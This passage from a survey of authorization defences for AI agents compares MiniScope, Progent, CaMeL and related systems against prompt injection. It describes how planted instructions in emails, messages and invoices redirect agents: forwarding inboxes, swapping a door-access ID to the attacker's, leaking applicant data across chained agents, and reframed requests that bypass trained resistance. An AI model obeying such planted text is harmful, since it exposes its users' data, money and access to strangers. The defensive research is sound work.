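MiniScope's calculation added only 1–6% to the time the agent took. Commercial models asked to choose the scopes themselves found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open models did so in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector could change and delete emails even though its interface only allowed reading them.

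Which set of permissions is "smallest" depends on how MiniScope weighs them. A simple count of operations gives permission to delete an email the same weight as permission to read one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is always a single best answer. For example, a task might need permission either to read every calendar or to edit one, where either would be enough, and which is safer depends on the user.

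MiniScope also calculates what the agent's plan needs, which may differ from what the user asked for. If a planted instruction has already changed the plan, the access request will cover the attacker's steps, and the user has to notice them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits, which is often enough for users to start approving requests without checking them. The researchers did not measure an attack success rate.

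MiniScope also wouldn't stop an agent with permission to send mail from sending a report to the wrong address. Zhu and colleagues could have restricted the recipient, but they chose broader scopes to avoid overwhelming people with permission requests.

### Letting the rules change during the task

Sometimes the access an agent needs becomes clear only after it has started work, such as when a user asks it to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. Shi and colleagues developed Progent, which handles such cases.

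1. A model reads the user's request and drafts a policy that lets the agent search for Alice's email and nothing else.
2. Alice's list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. These add authority, so they require approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting messages to that account. This only removes authority, so Progent accepts it automatically.
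4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model proposes allowing this, Progent again requires approval.

A solver, ordinary software that applies fixed logic, compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. It accepts the change without approval only if every call allowed by $P'$ is already allowed by $P$ ($P' \subseteq P$). Even if the model misinterprets an email, it can't give the agent new authority without approval.

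Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% in Agent Security Bench, with little loss of usefulness. In these tests the researchers approved every request for more authority, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates don't measure the protection from refusing such requests. They depend on the model usually drafting a reasonable policy even after it has read the attacker's text.

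When a person reviewed each addition, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. But the researchers assumed this person would reject malicious addresses and never allow payments to just anyone. Such a reviewer is much more careful than the people in most studies of permission prompts. Only 6% of changes needed approval, so Progent at least leaves people fewer decisions to make. Attacks aimed at the policy model raised the success rate only slightly.

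Most of the failures in Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that handwritten policies can contain mistakes and that planted text may cause an update to loosen the rules. Progent checks only tool calls, so a stranger's message could still make the assistant give its owner a false summary.

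### Planning before reading the stranger's text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, separates planning a task from reading outside text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A second model extracts information from outside text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check a policy before every tool call.

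If the owner asks only for a summary, the program contains no payment step, and no message can add one. This restores the fixed program that Hardy's solution relied on. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email can't stop a planted instruction from making the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL, however, can block that message if the policy specifies who may receive the data.

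The attacker can still influence values that the program is supposed to use. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID number from a recent message. The program was correct, but text planted in the message replaced the daughter's number with the attacker's, and CaMeL gave the attacker access. An invoice with a false account number would exploit the same weakness.

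Outside text can also determine which branch of a program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately and saves the rest for later, whoever writes an invoice can choose which happens to it. CaMeL guarantees only that the agent stays within the steps already in the program.

Policy checks can stop some harmful values, but they can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the checks on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments with no policies. A usefulness figure for CaMeL therefore means little without the policy settings.

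CaMeL has more trouble with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. The planning model never sees Alice's email, so it can't write a program to do what she asks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes another defence, tested CaMeL on seven simulated agents. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but kept only 31.0% of the agents' usefulness. It completed nothing for the three agents that handled GitHub, shopping and everyday tasks, because the planning model couldn't work out all the steps beforehand.

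Controlling a computer through its screen requires even more advance planning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL needed plans with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Many of these branches depended on what appeared on the screen, so an attacker has more choices to influence.

### Repairs to CaMeL

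Protecting every agent separately isn't enough when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second summarised them and a third sent the summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The summary contained a planted instruction, but the text had lost its untrusted status when it passed from one agent to another. The third agent therefore treated the instruction as part of its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

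The researchers fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure understates the risk from an attacker who knows about the weakness, as the job-application attack shows. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was smaller with stronger models.

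Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how CaMeL tracks information. CaMeL labels a value as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it alone, even though the unchanged value can also reveal the secret. The researchers built a system whose tracking rules they proved correct with computer-checked proofs. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

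Odersky and colleagues note that tracking also stops once a value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary, because the labels disappear.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the plan before it runs. For instance, it can require that the user confirm a payment before the program makes it. If the plan breaks a rule, the planning model has to correct it. This catches some problems before the agent acts, but it still requires a complete plan.

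Other researchers try to keep the agent working after a security rule has blocked it, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls controlled continuation. When tracking would leave an agent stuck, the system in *APPA* (2026) directs it to a permitted way to continue. The system completed 64.2–91% of tasks, and the researchers observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. These results hold for the policies they tested. The contact author works for the company Archestra.

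A developer could also set a limit on the agent's authority in advance and let it choose its own steps. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. Before the agent reads any project files, the harness sets the limit based on a prediction of what the task will require. The agent can act and pass authority to sub-agents only within that limit. This suits open-ended work better than a complete plan, but a prediction that is too generous leaves room for an attack, and one that is too strict stops the task.

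### Comparing the costs

The main difference between these systems is who has to make the difficult decisions.

| System | Who sets the limits | What happens if the task needs something new | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The owner or operator, in advance | The system refuses it | Trigger an unwanted payment to an approved payee |
| SEAgent | An administrator writes rules, and a model helps to label tools | The system allows it unless a rule matches | Use a path that no rule covers |
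| MiniScope | Services define scopes, and the user approves them | The user has to approve more access | Misuse any operation within an approved scope |
| Progent | A model drafts a policy, and a person or setting decides on additions | The system requests approval | Misuse a permitted call or falsify an answer |
| CaMeL | A model writes the plan, and a developer writes data policies | The task may fail | Supply a false value or influence a branch |

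ScopeGate's approach seems best for a mail assistant that pays the same few bills each month, because the owner can list the payees once and no message can change the list. Progent would be more useful for an agent with varied errands, provided that the user reads its requests for more authority. CaMeL suits routine jobs with predictable steps, especially when the agent reads a lot of text from strangers.

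The published attack rates can't show which system is safest, because the researchers used different models, tasks and policies, and most tested their own system. Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that tried to make the agent book a different, legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person in the same way. That is true, but a traveller would still end up in the wrong hotel, and checking whether the agent may make bookings wouldn't prevent that.

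*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that enforcing information-flow rules reduced usefulness less in systems with more connections between agents. A result for one agent may therefore not apply to a team.

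### Training models to resist

Model developers can also train their systems to ignore planted instructions. In tests by Shi and colleagues with no other defence in place, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist them, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o. The Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test resisted nearly every attack, even with all permission checks switched off.

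Training has some advantages over external checks. The user doesn't have to write a policy or answer more prompts, and the agent can still handle tasks that nobody planned for. A well-trained model might also notice that an invoice looks suspicious or refuse to repeat a false claim in a summary, which a check on tool calls can't do. If an agent can't spend money or reveal private data, good training may be enough.

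But a low rate in a test only describes how a model responded to certain attacks, so it is not a security boundary. GLM-4.7 went from obeying 28% of the time to every time when only the framing of the request changed. Ji and colleagues got past the SecAlign training method in their smart-home test by adding a guest's instruction to the owner's request. A new version of a model may also behave differently from the one tested.

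An external rule can also fail if someone writes it badly or leaves a way around it, but making an email more persuasive won't add a stranger to ScopeGate's payee list.

Training and external limits work well together. Adding Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B. Training can reduce how often an agent attempts harmful actions, including those the rules allow, while external limits restrict what it can do when training fails.
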